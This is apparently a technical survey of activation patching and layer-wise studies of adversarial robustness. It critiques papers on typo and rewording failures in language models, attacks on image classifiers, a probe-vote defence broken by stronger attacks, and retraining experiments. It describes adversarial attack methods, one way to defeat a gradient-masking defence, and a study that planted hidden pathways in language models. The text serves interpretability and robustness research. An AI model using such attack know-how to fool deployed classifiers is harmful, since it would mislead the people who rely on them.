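In the two-input network, the clean run uses the input (1, 1), and the perturbed run adds a step of length 0.1 along (0.287, 0.958), the direction that changes the output most.

| Units taken from the perturbed run | Layer 1 | Output | Share of the total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0.5) | 1.3 | 0% |
| Unit 1 | (3.086, 0.5) | 1.309 | 8% |
| Unit 2 | (3, 0.548) | 1.396 | 92% |
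| Both | (3.086, 0.548) | 1.404 | 100% |

Unit 1 moves by 0.086 and unit 2 by 0.048, but unit 2 accounts for almost all of the change in output. In this linear network, the effect of swapping a unit's activation is the unit's displacement times its influence on the output. That influence is 0.1 for unit 1 and 2 for unit 2. The product stays the same when we rescale a unit and adjust its output weight to compensate, although both factors change.

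Researchers also put clean activations into the perturbed run to see how much of the clean output returns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends dividing the recovered amount by the gap between the clean and perturbed outputs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. It also recommends measuring how much higher the correct answer scores than a rival, which is often more informative than the probability of a single answer.

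Every swap requires another run, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out. Testing each layer and token position separately in a 32-layer model with a 200-token prompt takes 6,400 runs. A common shortcut, attribution patching, multiplies each activation's change between the two runs by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. One backward pass then gives estimates for all single-unit swaps, but these estimates fail in the same cases as other derivative-based estimates.

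### Why only partial swaps are informative

If we replace the whole layer, the back part receives exactly what it received in the perturbed run, so the output is the perturbed run's output, B(F(x + η)). This is true at every split point. Because a complete swap at layer 3 gives the same output as one at layer 30, we can't use complete swaps to tell which of the two layers is at fault. Distinguishing one set of activations from another requires a partial swap.

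Replacing the vector at one token position in a transformer is only a partial swap, because a complete swap includes all positions. The result of a partial swap depends on where the network keeps the relevant information at that depth. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates this in an image transformer that counts objects. Copying the token that covered an additional object into the one-object run raised the count from one to two, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying the token of an object present in both pictures from the one-object run into the two-object run lowered the count from two to one. By then, that object's token evidently carried some information about the total. A swap that works well at a layer therefore doesn't show that something went wrong in that layer.

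When a language model writes a long answer, swapping activations after one layer may not remove all effects of the perturbation. Each layer stores keys and values for the prompt's tokens, and the model uses them to generate every new token. If a researcher replaces the vectors at all prompt positions after layer 20 with those from the clean run, the first new token is the same as in the clean run. But unless the researcher also replaces the keys and values in the first 20 layers, these still come from the perturbed prompt and can affect every token after the first. A later swap leaves more layers with perturbed keys and values.

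### Channels in the first layer of image classifiers

In 2024, Coppola and Lee used swapping to find out which feature maps carry an attack's effect to the output, a procedure they called Adversarial Intervention. They copied whole channels from the attacked image's run into the clean run. They measured the effect on logits as the average distance between the class scores before and after the swap, and the effect on accuracy as the share of images that the network then misclassified. They used only images that the network had originally classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

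They scored each channel by averaging the effect over all sets of a given size that contained it. With 16 channels there are 560 sets of three, and each channel belongs to 105 of them. They tried all 65,535 possible sets in the two smaller networks, and sets of up to four channels in the largest. All three networks were trained normally, without a defence, and the main attack, Auto-PGD, reduced each one's accuracy to 0%.

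| Images | Network | Channels in the first layer | Largest effects of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 7s | Small network with 4 convolutional layers | 16 | Some sets of seven cut accuracy by more than 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | One channel cut it by up to 19%, three by up to 98% |
| Imagenette | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | Some sets of four cut it by more than 50% |

In ResNet-20, swapping any single channel cut accuracy by at most 19%, but swapping three together cut it by 98%, far more than the 57% maximum if their effects added up. This is partly because accuracy changes only when a wrong class overtakes the right one. Three swaps that each close 40% of the gap between the two classes change the prediction only when combined. The effect on logits has no such threshold, so it is the better measure for ranking channels.

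Coppola and Lee repeated the ResNet-20 experiment with the Carlini-Wagner attack and with HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The same sets of channels had the largest effects on the logits under all three attacks, but under the two additional attacks, accuracy collapsed only when almost all the channels were swapped. Coppola and Lee concluded that the attacks affect the hidden layer in very different ways, but there may be a simpler explanation. Both additional attacks look for a perturbation that barely succeeds, so leaving out a few channels may be enough to return the image to the correct class. Auto-PGD tries to maximize the loss within its perturbation budget, so part of its perturbation may be enough to cause a misclassification.

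The most vulnerable channels tended to have kernels with a large L2 norm. Coppola and Lee suggest that larger weights amplify the attack. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than their plots make it look, because they plot each channel once for every set size. The correlation for ResNet-20 is based on only 16 separate kernels. Batch normalisation also usually rescales the channels after a convolution in a ResNet, so a large norm can't be the whole explanation.

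The experiments covered only the first convolutional layer. They show that some of its channels matter far more than others under attack, but not that the first layer contributes more to the attack's effect than later layers. Swapping all 16 channels reproduces the attack completely, as would swapping all the channels at any other split point. Coppola and Lee extend their conclusion to "shallow layers" in general, but supporting that claim would require the same experiment at several depths.

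### Typos in five language models

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) compared layers at every depth to test whether the layers whose activations change most after a typo are also the ones where swapping in activations from the clean run restores the answer, and whether those are the best layers to repair. They used five language models from 2024 with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, and ran most of the tests on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They corrupted the problems with typing errors, scanning errors, misplaced spaces, changed capitals, speech-like substitutions and homophones.

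Sensitivity was measured by averaging each layer's vectors over all tokens and calculating the cosine divergence between the clean and perturbed averages. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2, the divergence was large at the start, and between 21% and 60% of it had disappeared by the last layer. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, it started small and grew with depth. Almost none of the initial divergence disappeared in these three models, except with homophones, where 35% to 40% did.

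The build-up was stronger in larger models of the same family. Labiosa and colleagues divided the average divergence in the last third of the layers by the average in the first third. The ratio was 1.59 for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 with 7 billion and 4.10 with 14 billion, and it rose with model size for each of the six kinds of corruption. Two Llama models had ratios of 2.08 and 5.29, although they come from different releases. A stronger build-up doesn't necessarily mean more errors. In a separate test with three other kinds of typo, Llama 3 had about five times the final divergence of Phi-3.5, yet it kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept 60% to 72%.

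The experiment used problems that a model solved in the clean version but not in the perturbed one. Each swap put the clean activations from one layer into the perturbed run, and the measure was how often the model then answered correctly. As a check, all layers were also swapped at once, which should restore every correct answer. If this restored fewer than 80% of a model's correct answers, that model's results were treated as exploratory.

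| Model | Divergence with depth | Answers restored by swapping all layers | Correlation between a layer's divergence and its recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Shrinks | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Grows | 90% | −0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Grows | 67% | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | Grows | At most 65% | −0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Shrinks | 60% | 0.39 |

Only Phi-3.5, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 14B passed, Qwen at 85%. In Phi-3.5 and Llama 3, swaps worked best in early layers, and layers with more divergence had lower recovery rates. In Qwen, swaps in the early, middle and last thirds of the layers restored 73%, 71% and 42% of answers. A control swap of random activations restored 20.5%, so some of those recoveries may have been due to chance.

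The negative correlations are much less certain than they look. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so Labiosa and colleagues put the effective sample size at only 3 to 5. With five independent layers, a rank correlation of 0.9 or more in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with their reported p-values below 0.001.

Labiosa and colleagues do not specify which token positions they swapped, which also matters. If they swapped only some positions, late swaps would tend to fail because the typo's effects had already spread to other tokens. If they swapped all of them, late swaps could still fail because the earlier layers would keep what they had stored from the corrupted prompt. In either case, recovery would tend to fall with depth. Since divergence rises with depth in Llama 3, the two would be negatively correlated there even if they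 were otherwise unrelated. This doesn't explain the Phi-3.5 result, which is puzzling for a different reason. Labiosa and colleagues describe both divergence and recovery in Phi-3.5 as high in the early layers, which would suggest a positive correlation unless divergence drops very steeply after the first layer or two.

The shift in token positions that typos can cause may be why swapping all layers did not restore every answer.

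To test repair, they trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, in about five consecutive layers at a time. These are the changes in accuracy on corrupted problems, in percentage points, for the three models whose results they considered usable:

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Worst window | Deepest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −5.3 (layers 10–14) | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.6 | −7.8 (layers 8–11) | +0.3 |
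| Llama 3 8B | −2.5 | −6.4 (layers 5–9) | +1.1 |

Most of the adapters did harm, and the best ones barely helped. A high recovery rate did not identify a good place for an adapter, but it did not reliably identify the worst place either. Labiosa and colleagues go further and say that the layers the diagnostics flagged were the worst places, but their figures do not support this. In Phi-3.5, swaps worked best at layers 1 to 8, but adapters there lowered the score by only about one point, while those in layers 10 to 14 lowered it by more than five. When they retrained the adapters and added layers 10 to 14 for Llama 3, that window did worst in that model too, at −12.2 points.

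Their explanation is that an adapter also changes how the network processes clean text, and an early adapter disturbs every layer after it. They measured this disturbance and found it was largest for the earliest windows. A swap doesn't cause this disturbance because it inserts the correct activations for one particular problem, while an adapter has to apply the same learned correction to every input.

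### Reworded maths problems

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, reworded 677 GSM8K problems in ways that should not affect the answer, either replacing the characters' names or rewriting the numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". The rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one on 45.1% of the problems for Mistral 7B, 33.5% for Llama 3 8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Rewriting numbers did more damage than changing names in all three models.

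They first read each layer's provisional prediction by passing its activations straight to the model's output stage, a method called the logit lens. On problems where the answer changed, the predictions for the two versions first differed about two layers earlier than on problems where it didn't. The gap between them was also more likely to widen from one layer to the next. But given a random pair of problems, one where the answer changed and one where it didn't, the best of these measures identified the changed one only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

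Han and colleagues then swapped activations from the original problem into the reworded run at the "diverging token positions", one layer at a time, on 60 failures per model. They counted a failure as recoverable if the swap at any layer restored the answer. In Llama 3, 43 failures were recoverable, compared with three in Mistral and none in Qwen2.5. They conclude that failures are localised in Llama 3 but spread out in the other two models.

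The zero for Qwen2.5 is suspicious, however. Replacing the embeddings of all the changed words would turn the reworded problem back into the original, which would restore every answer. Swaps in the first few layers should come close to that, since the change has had little chance to spread to other positions. Failure at every layer suggests that the swaps missed some of the relevant positions or that the positions in the two runs did not line up. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on the position of the answer token. The models' ranking also resembles the one in Labiosa's check, where swapping all layers worked well in Llama 3 and poorly in Mistral and Qwen2.5. Han and colleagues did not include such a check in their criteria for classifying failures, so their categories may partly reflect how well the procedure works on each model.

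Another experiment suggests the same conclusion. Setting the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward component to zero brought back the correct answer for up to 29 of the 60 failures in Qwen2.5. This helped more often than restoring the correct activations did. Each answer had 56 chances to change, with two components in each of 28 layers, so some of those recoveries may have been accidental.

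The repair results agree only weakly with the classification. Adding a correction to the activations fixed 12.2% of the failures in Llama 3, compared with 7.2% in Qwen2.5 and 5.2% in Mistral. Fine-tuning layers 3 to 5 of Llama 3 fixed 11.3%. Labiosa's adapters in nearby layers of the same model lowered its overall accuracy. The two results don't conflict, because Han and colleagues counted only problems that the model had previously got wrong, and a repair can fix some of those while causing errors on problems the model used to get right.

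### Effects that depend on each other

In the two-input network, the shares of units 1 and 2 add up to 100%, and they are the same whichever way we swap. This is because the back part is linear. Suppose instead that two units are both at 1 in the clean run and at 0 in the perturbed run:

| Back part computes | Change reproduced by putting perturbed unit 1 into the clean run | Change undone by putting clean unit 1 into the perturbed run |
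|---|---|---|
| The sum of the units | 50% | 50% |
| The larger of the two | 0% | 100% |
| The smaller of the two | 100% | 0% |

When the back part of the network outputs the larger of two units' values, disturbing one unit has no effect, as with occlusion, but restoring one unit fully repairs the output. When it outputs the smaller value, disturbing one unit has the full effect and restoring one has none.

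Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analysed the difference between the two directions of swapping. It equals an interaction term,

clean output − (clean run with the perturbed unit) − (perturbed run with the clean unit) + perturbed output.

The interaction term is zero for the sum, −1 for the larger value and +1 for the smaller. They proved that if the back part is smooth, the size of this term is at most the product of the displacement of the swapped component, the displacement of everything that bypasses it, and a measure of the back part's curvature. Halving a small perturbation therefore roughly halves the effects of the swaps but quarters the interaction. Interactions matter more for attacks that move the layer a long way than for slight changes to the input.

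They tested this on attention heads, mostly in GPT-2. For prompts that differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, swapping clean outputs into the corrupted run ranked the heads almost identically to swapping corrupted outputs into the clean run, with a correlation of 0.996. For a task with more dissimilar prompts, the correlation was as low as 0.10. In another task, the model had to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. One head ranked first, with an effect of 2.58, when they swapped its clean output into the corrupted run, but twelfth, with an effect of 0.29, when they swapped its corrupted output into the clean run.

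Redundancy between components can hide a cause. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later measured this for single heads. Swapping one backup head in GPT-2 had an effect of only 0.05, which rose to 0.31 after they disabled the heads that normally supply the name. Another head lowered the correct name's lead by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 when the main heads were disabled. Someone who swaps one component at a time would dismiss the first of these heads and misjudge the second.

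Swapping several components together can reveal such interactions. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how much single swaps leave undetermined. If the output is a cubic function of two units, and the second depends linearly on the first, the function has 10 coefficients, but even unlimited single swaps can determine only 7 combinations of them. With five units, single swaps determine 16 combinations of the 56 coefficients. But the number of possible joint swaps grows quickly. Testing all sets of EfficientNetV2's 32 first-layer channels would take more than 4 billion runs per image, which is why Coppola and Lee stopped at four.

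Interactions are not always large. Kadu and colleagues changed one head in GPT-2's name-completion circuit and measured how much this altered the effect of a later head that depends on it. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size. They call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The result is compatible with the large interactions above because those are between one head and everything that bypasses it, not between two particular heads.

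### Mixtures that no input produces

A mixture of two runs may be a state that the network never reaches on any real input. This can't happen in the two-input network. For example, swapping only unit 1 in layer 1 gives (3.086, 0.5), which is also the layer's response to the ordinary input (1.029, 1). In ResNet-20, however, if we replace 3 of the 16 first-layer channels, the other 13 still contain 13,312 activations, which is usually more than enough to determine all 3,072 colour values of the clean image. Only the clean image could then produce those 13 channels, and it doesn't produce the 3 replaced ones, so no image produces the mixture.

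In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that combining coordinates from two of a layer's natural states can produce an unnatural one, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. For example, if the natural states for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states in practice with three common ways of editing activations.

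Such a state does no harm if the difference lies in directions that don't affect the later layers. But it could activate a pathway that the network doesn't use on real inputs, so that the swap produces the expected answer for the wrong reason. To see whether researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts unless an intervention pushed the later layers outside their usual range.

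Rejecting swaps that put the layer too far from its natural states did not work as a safeguard. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the others, by two distance measures used in earlier work. A better test was to force the units in later layers back into their normal ranges and check whether the answer stayed the same. This worked when individual units had left their normal ranges, but was less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

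In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal ranges. In one test on Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30%, but they had trained that intervention to avoid the direction that normally carries the information. Ordinary swaps therefore seem fairly safe from this problem, although the test can miss pathways that keep every unit within its normal range.

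Swapping activations between a clean run and a slightly perturbed one is somewhat safer than other swaps, because the mixture is never further from the clean state than the perturbed state is. This is only partly reassuring for adversarial examples, where a small displacement can change the network's answer. One way to check Coppola and Lee's result would be to add random noise of the same length as the attack's displacement to the same three channels. If accuracy stayed high, the damage would come from the direction of the attack, not simply from combining mismatched channels.

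## Attacking or retraining one part of the network

Activation swapping uses an existing perturbation and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Researchers can also design a perturbation to disturb one chosen layer, or retrain the layers on one side of a split point while keeping the other side fixed. They use both methods to find which layers make a network easy to fool, but the results seem to conflict. The attacks suggest that an adversarial example fools only the last few layers, whereas the retraining experiments suggest that the early layers are the weak point.

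### Attacking one layer and reading the class from all of them

Researchers usually train a linear probe to test whether a layer's activations still indicate the right class. The probe is a classifier that computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those activations. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the network's.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained CIFAR-10 probes on the layers of a ResNet152 image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They then ran 128 attacks on the final classifier, each targeting a particular wrong class with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The probes became more accurate with depth on clean images. The attacks reduced their accuracy only slightly, except in the very last layers. The probability they gave to the attacker's chosen class rose only in those layers. If an attack made the network label a dog as a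 car, for example, most intermediate probes would still label it a dog.

Next, Fort and Lakshminarayanan aimed attacks at the probes themselves. An attack of this kind typically takes many small steps, each of which changes the colour values in the direction that raises the chosen probe's loss, and trims any change that exceeds the budget. They varied both the probe under attack and the probe they read out. The accuracy of the probe under attack fell to zero, but the damage was mostly confined to nearby layers. The network divided roughly into three groups:

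| Target of the attack | Early probes | Middle probes | Late probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early layer | Fooled | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected |
| A middle layer | Mostly unaffected | Fooled | Mostly unaffected |
| A late layer | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected | Fooled |

They call this pattern adversarial layer de-correlation.

The probes failed completely when attacked directly. A middle probe gave the right class in the first experiment only because the attack was aimed at something else, so that result doesn't mean the intermediate layers are robust.

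An early probe's failure may also have more to do with the probe than with the layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan enlarged the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, the first convolution of ResNet152 produces about 800,000 activations, so a ten-class probe on that layer has about 8 million weights. They trained each probe in a single pass over 50,000 images. An attack can exploit many tiny errors in the weights at once. If the following layers barely respond to changes in the direction the attack uses, the disturbance will fade and the later probes will be unaffected.

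Layer-targeted attacks are also used to fool models the attacker can't inspect. The intermediate level attack of 2019 and the layer-wise disruption attacks of Inkawhich and colleagues in 2020 disturb a hidden layer of one model to produce images that fool another. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) applied this approach to face-recognition models and found that disturbing feature maps near the middle of the network tended to transfer best. These results measure how well an attack transfers between models, but they don't identify which layer causes either model's mistakes.

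### A defence built on the probes

A vote among the probes should resist attack if no single perturbation can fool the early, middle and late layers together. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a classifier on this idea. It receives each picture at four resolutions, with random noise and shifts, and combines the probes' scores using a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each probe's highest score from all of that probe's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the probes from all of that class's scores. It then ranks the classes by their third-highest adjusted score, which keeps one overconfident probe from deciding the result.

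They reported high accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard series of attacks, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution input alone gave 41%, adding the vote among the probes raised this to 53%, and combining three such models gave 72%. The vote was much weaker without the multi-resolution input, keeping some accuracy at 5/255, well below the standard budget of 8/255.

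Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that most of the reported robustness came from attacks that were too weak. They trained the defence with the released code, attacked 100 test images at 8/255, and improved the attack one step at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
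| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The original evaluation suffered from gradient masking. The noise and the CrossMax rule make the loss so jagged that its gradient is a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by attacking a version that averages the probes' scores, then using the resulting images against the real model. An earlier version of their paper overstated the damage because a bug, which Fort found, let the perturbations exceed the budget. The figures above are corrected.

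The re-evaluation refutes the claim of high robustness. It also undermines Fort and Lakshminarayanan's hypothesis that a model is robust if attacks on it produce changes that people can interpret, since attacks on this model often produced such changes. Zhang and colleagues still consider the multi-resolution method useful for visualising models, generating and editing images, and creating attacks that transfer to other models.

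They did not repeat the probe measurements, so the de-correlation finding still holds for attacks aimed at one layer. But it is no longer good evidence for a defence, because an attacker who targets all the probes at once can usually find a small perturbation that defeats their combined vote.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, repeated part of the design with an even simpler way of reading the class. At each layer, they averaged the activations of each class's training images, then assigned a test image to the class whose average was closest in direction to the image's own activations. They used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. Their full method first tries to detect attacked images. It classifies the images it flags by a vote among layers 2, 3 and 4, and the rest with the ordinary classifier.

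| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary classifier | 92.0% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-20 | Detection and layer vote | 82.8% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-20 | Adversarial training | 77.6% | 52.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary classifier | 92.2% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Detection and layer vote | 80.0% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 78.5% | 50.7% |

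Sun and colleagues' experiment shows that the right class can often still be read from intermediate layers of these smaller networks when the attack targets the output. The effect was weaker than in ResNet152, but the difference could come from the networks or from how the class was read. Sun and colleagues take the result as evidence that ordinary networks are inherently robust, but they attacked only the final classifier, never the detector or the vote, and they chose the three layers for their accuracy on attacked images.

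### Retraining one side of the cut

A retraining experiment changes the network as well as the input:

1. Train the whole network, either on clean images (ordinary training) or on adversarial examples.
2. Cut it at a split point and freeze one part.
3. Reset the other part to random weights and train it again, using the other kind of training.
4. Compute a new attack on the recombined network and measure its accuracy.

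In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 into six modules each and retrained some of the modules. On CIFAR-10, a network was robust to perturbations of up to 8/255 only if the most recent training of its early modules was adversarial. Adversarially retraining only the late modules of an ordinary network didn't help. Retraining the first two modules of a robust network on clean images destroyed its robustness but barely changed its accuracy on clean images.

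They also moved the cut through ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer brought the largest gain in robustness, and layers after the seventh added little. They tried every combination of modules to check whether a mixture of early and late ones might do better than a single cut, but the early modules remained essential.

The results were less clear for larger images. The later modules mattered more on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet dataset, the middle modules also played a major role, though Siddiqui and Breuel tested only ResNet-50 there, with perturbations of up to 4/255 and a less computationally intensive form of adversarial training. They suggest that larger objects require units that respond to a wider area, and that the early modules of ResNet-50 contain too few of its weights to provide robustness alone. Their experiments therefore don't fully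 support their conclusion that retraining the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient".

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion, but their detailed figures complicate it. They used CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a small ResNet with 20 convolutions, counting those on its skip connections. Ordinary training gave 0% accuracy under attack and adversarial training gave 48.4%. These are the accuracies of the mixed networks under attack:

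| Frozen part | Retrained part | Cut after 5 convolutions | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary front | Adversarial back | 43.1% | 17.5% | Training failed |
| Adversarial front | Ordinary back | 1.4% | 12.5% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary back | Adversarial front | 13.6% | 29.8% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial back | Ordinary front | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

In the last row, retraining the first five convolutions of a robust network on clean images removes nearly all of its robustness, which is consistent with Siddiqui and Breuel. But the first row shows that a network can be robust without an adversarially trained front part. When five ordinary convolutions were frozen, adversarial training of the remaining layers recovered most of the robustness of the fully adversarially trained network. An adversarially trained front part isn't sufficient either, since five adversarially trained convolutions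 followed by an ordinary back part gave only 1.4%.

The 13.6% accuracy under attack in the third row comes from a network that had hardly learned the task. When Bakiskan and colleagues retrained only the first five convolutions and left the ordinary back part frozen, the network classified just 17% of clean images correctly.

They based their conclusion mostly on the loss, because when accuracy is near zero, it doesn't show whether a network is slightly wrong or confidently wrong. With an adversarially trained front part and an ordinary back part, the loss under attack fell from 38.1 with no adversarially trained convolutions to 19.8 with five, 10.7 with ten and 6.8 with fifteen. The first few layers reduced the loss most, but a loss of 19.8 still corresponds to a probability of about one in 400 million for the right class. The loss also depends on the size of the class scores, so halving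 all the scores would roughly halve a loss this large without changing any prediction.

The early layers limited the result more in Bakiskan and colleagues' version of VGG-16, which has 13 convolutions and reached 42.5% with full adversarial training. When the first two convolutions were frozen after ordinary training, adversarial training of the rest gave 33.5%. With three frozen it gave 22.7%, and with four the network learned nothing. Each experiment was run only once, so small differences between figures may be due to chance, but the trends hold across many choices of where to divide the network.

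### Perturbation-to-signal ratios

Bakiskan and colleagues attribute the importance of early layers to how a perturbation grows. They measured the relative displacement after each convolution, which they call the perturbation-to-signal ratio. They averaged this ratio over the images and compared the ordinary network with the adversarially trained one. The perturbation grew much more in the ordinary network. On a logarithmic scale, the gap widened rapidly in the early layers and more slowly after that.

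They infer that a perturbation will grow out of control unless the early layers limit it. They think this also explains why training failed when too many ordinary layers at the front were frozen, since the later layers received activations too distorted to learn from. That is plausible, but without a random-noise control, it remains possible that the ordinary layers amplify changes of any kind.

The ratio also poorly predicts what the back part can tolerate. The gap widened fastest in the early layers, yet an adversarially trained back part still reached 43.1% on top of five ordinary convolutions. Relative displacement measures how far the activations have moved, but a retrained back part can work as long as the classes remain separate in some directions.

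### Adding noise to hidden layers during training

Another way to compare layers is to disturb them during training and see which disturbances make the finished network more robust. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* by adding noise to the hidden activations. At each training step, their method takes the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's activations, which ordinary training already computes. It adds noise in that direction on the next forward pass, so that the network learns to give the right answer despite the noise. They usually repeated this several times for each batch of images.

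In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, robustness improved as noise was extended from the first layer to the first four, but adding it to more layers made the network less robust. When noise was added to just one layer, the benefit was smaller in deeper layers. Replacing the stored mean and variance in one batch normalisation layer of a finished network with those from an ordinary network did more damage in early layers than in late ones.

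These comparisons used a one-step attack, which is a lenient test, so the ranking of layers might be different under a stronger attack. Against a stronger attack with many steps, the complete method left VGG-16 with 28.9% accuracy, compared with 41.4% for standard adversarial training. The method did better than adversarial training on clean images (91.7% versus 83.1%) and against the Carlini-Wagner attack (48.1% versus 42.4%).

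The ranking also depends on how much noise each layer receives relative to the size of its activations. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that early layers are important because noise added there passes through more weight matrices before reaching the output. But their proof gives only an upper bound on the noise's effect, and the actual effect may be far smaller.

### When a robust front part is enough

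Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, tried to prove when a robust front part makes the whole network robust. They call a front part F semirobust if some function G can still read the right class from its activations under the worst perturbation within the budget. Formally, with y as the true label, the condition is

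average over images of [ the minimum over η of y·G(F(x + η)) ] ≥ γ,

where γ sets the required level. For two classes labelled 1 and −1, the product is 1 when G is right and −1 when it is wrong.

This is a stricter version of the probe experiment. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's intermediate probes were accurate under an attack aimed at the network's output, but semirobustness requires a read-out that stays accurate when the attack targets the read-out itself. The definition allows any function G, so a layer may still have the property even if one linear probe fails.

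The theorem states that if the front part is semirobust, the remaining layers are too, provided that every later layer meets two conditions:

- Within each class, the layer shares at least a certain amount of information with the layer before it, even under perturbation.
- A measure of the statistical dependence between the two layers is at most some number U, and the average of y·G rises by at least 1 + U from one layer to the next, for every allowed perturbation.

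The second condition is so demanding that the theorem has little practical use. The measure of dependence is 1 when the two layers are independent within each class and higher otherwise, so U must be at least 1 and the average must rise by at least 2. With labels of 1 and −1, that could happen only if the read-out went from always wrong to always right. For a semirobust front part with a positive γ, the average starts above zero, so the next layer can never meet the condition.

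If G may output larger numbers, the condition can be satisfied, but for the wrong reason. Multiplying a layer's scores by a large enough number produces the required rise without changing any prediction. This works only if the layer's read-out is already right on average under attack, and the theorem was supposed to establish that the later layers are right under attack.

The experiments are more useful. Craig and colleagues trained networks first on clean images and then adversarially. They put the back part from the ordinary network onto the robust front part, and then trained only the back part on adversarial examples. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the best of ten trials in the last column:

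| Network | Layers in the back part | Fully adversarial network | Robust front, ordinary back | After adversarial training of the back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 39.5% | 32.1% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 39.5% | 16.6% | 40.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 4 | 41.7% | 33.9% | 41.8% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 12 | 41.7% | 28.3% | 43.3% |

A robust front part makes the rest easier to train. The back part needed, on average, one to about eight passes over the training data to match the fully adversarial network. But it still needed adversarial examples, without which the longer back parts performed much worse.

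The information shared between layers did not explain these differences. The ordinary back part often had about as much shared information as the retrained one, even though its accuracy under attack was much lower. Craig and colleagues acknowledge that this measure alone may not capture the dependence that matters for robustness.

### Weak early layers and a fooled final layer

The claims that early layers are the weak point and that only the last layers are fooled can both be true of the same network, because they come from different kinds of experiment. A probe experiment keeps the network and the perturbation fixed and changes only how the class is read, whereas retraining changes part of the network and lets the attacker compute a new perturbation.

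A layer with two units shows how the results can differ. Suppose its activations are (1, 1) in the clean run, and the back part adds them and chooses class A, the correct class, if the sum is positive. An attack changes the activations to (−5, 1). The displacement is 6, more than four times the length of the clean activations. The sum falls from 2 to −4, so the network chooses the wrong class. But a probe that reads only the second unit still gives class A, so the correct class can be read from the layer even though the output is wrong.

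Retraining either part could repair this network. A retrained front part could keep the first unit from moving so far, and a retrained back part could rely on the second unit instead. Whether the second repair works depends on how far a new attack can lower the second unit. If the budget allows at most 0.5, the repaired network is safe, but if it allows 2, the network fails again. The probe can't distinguish these cases because the original attack didn't change the second unit.

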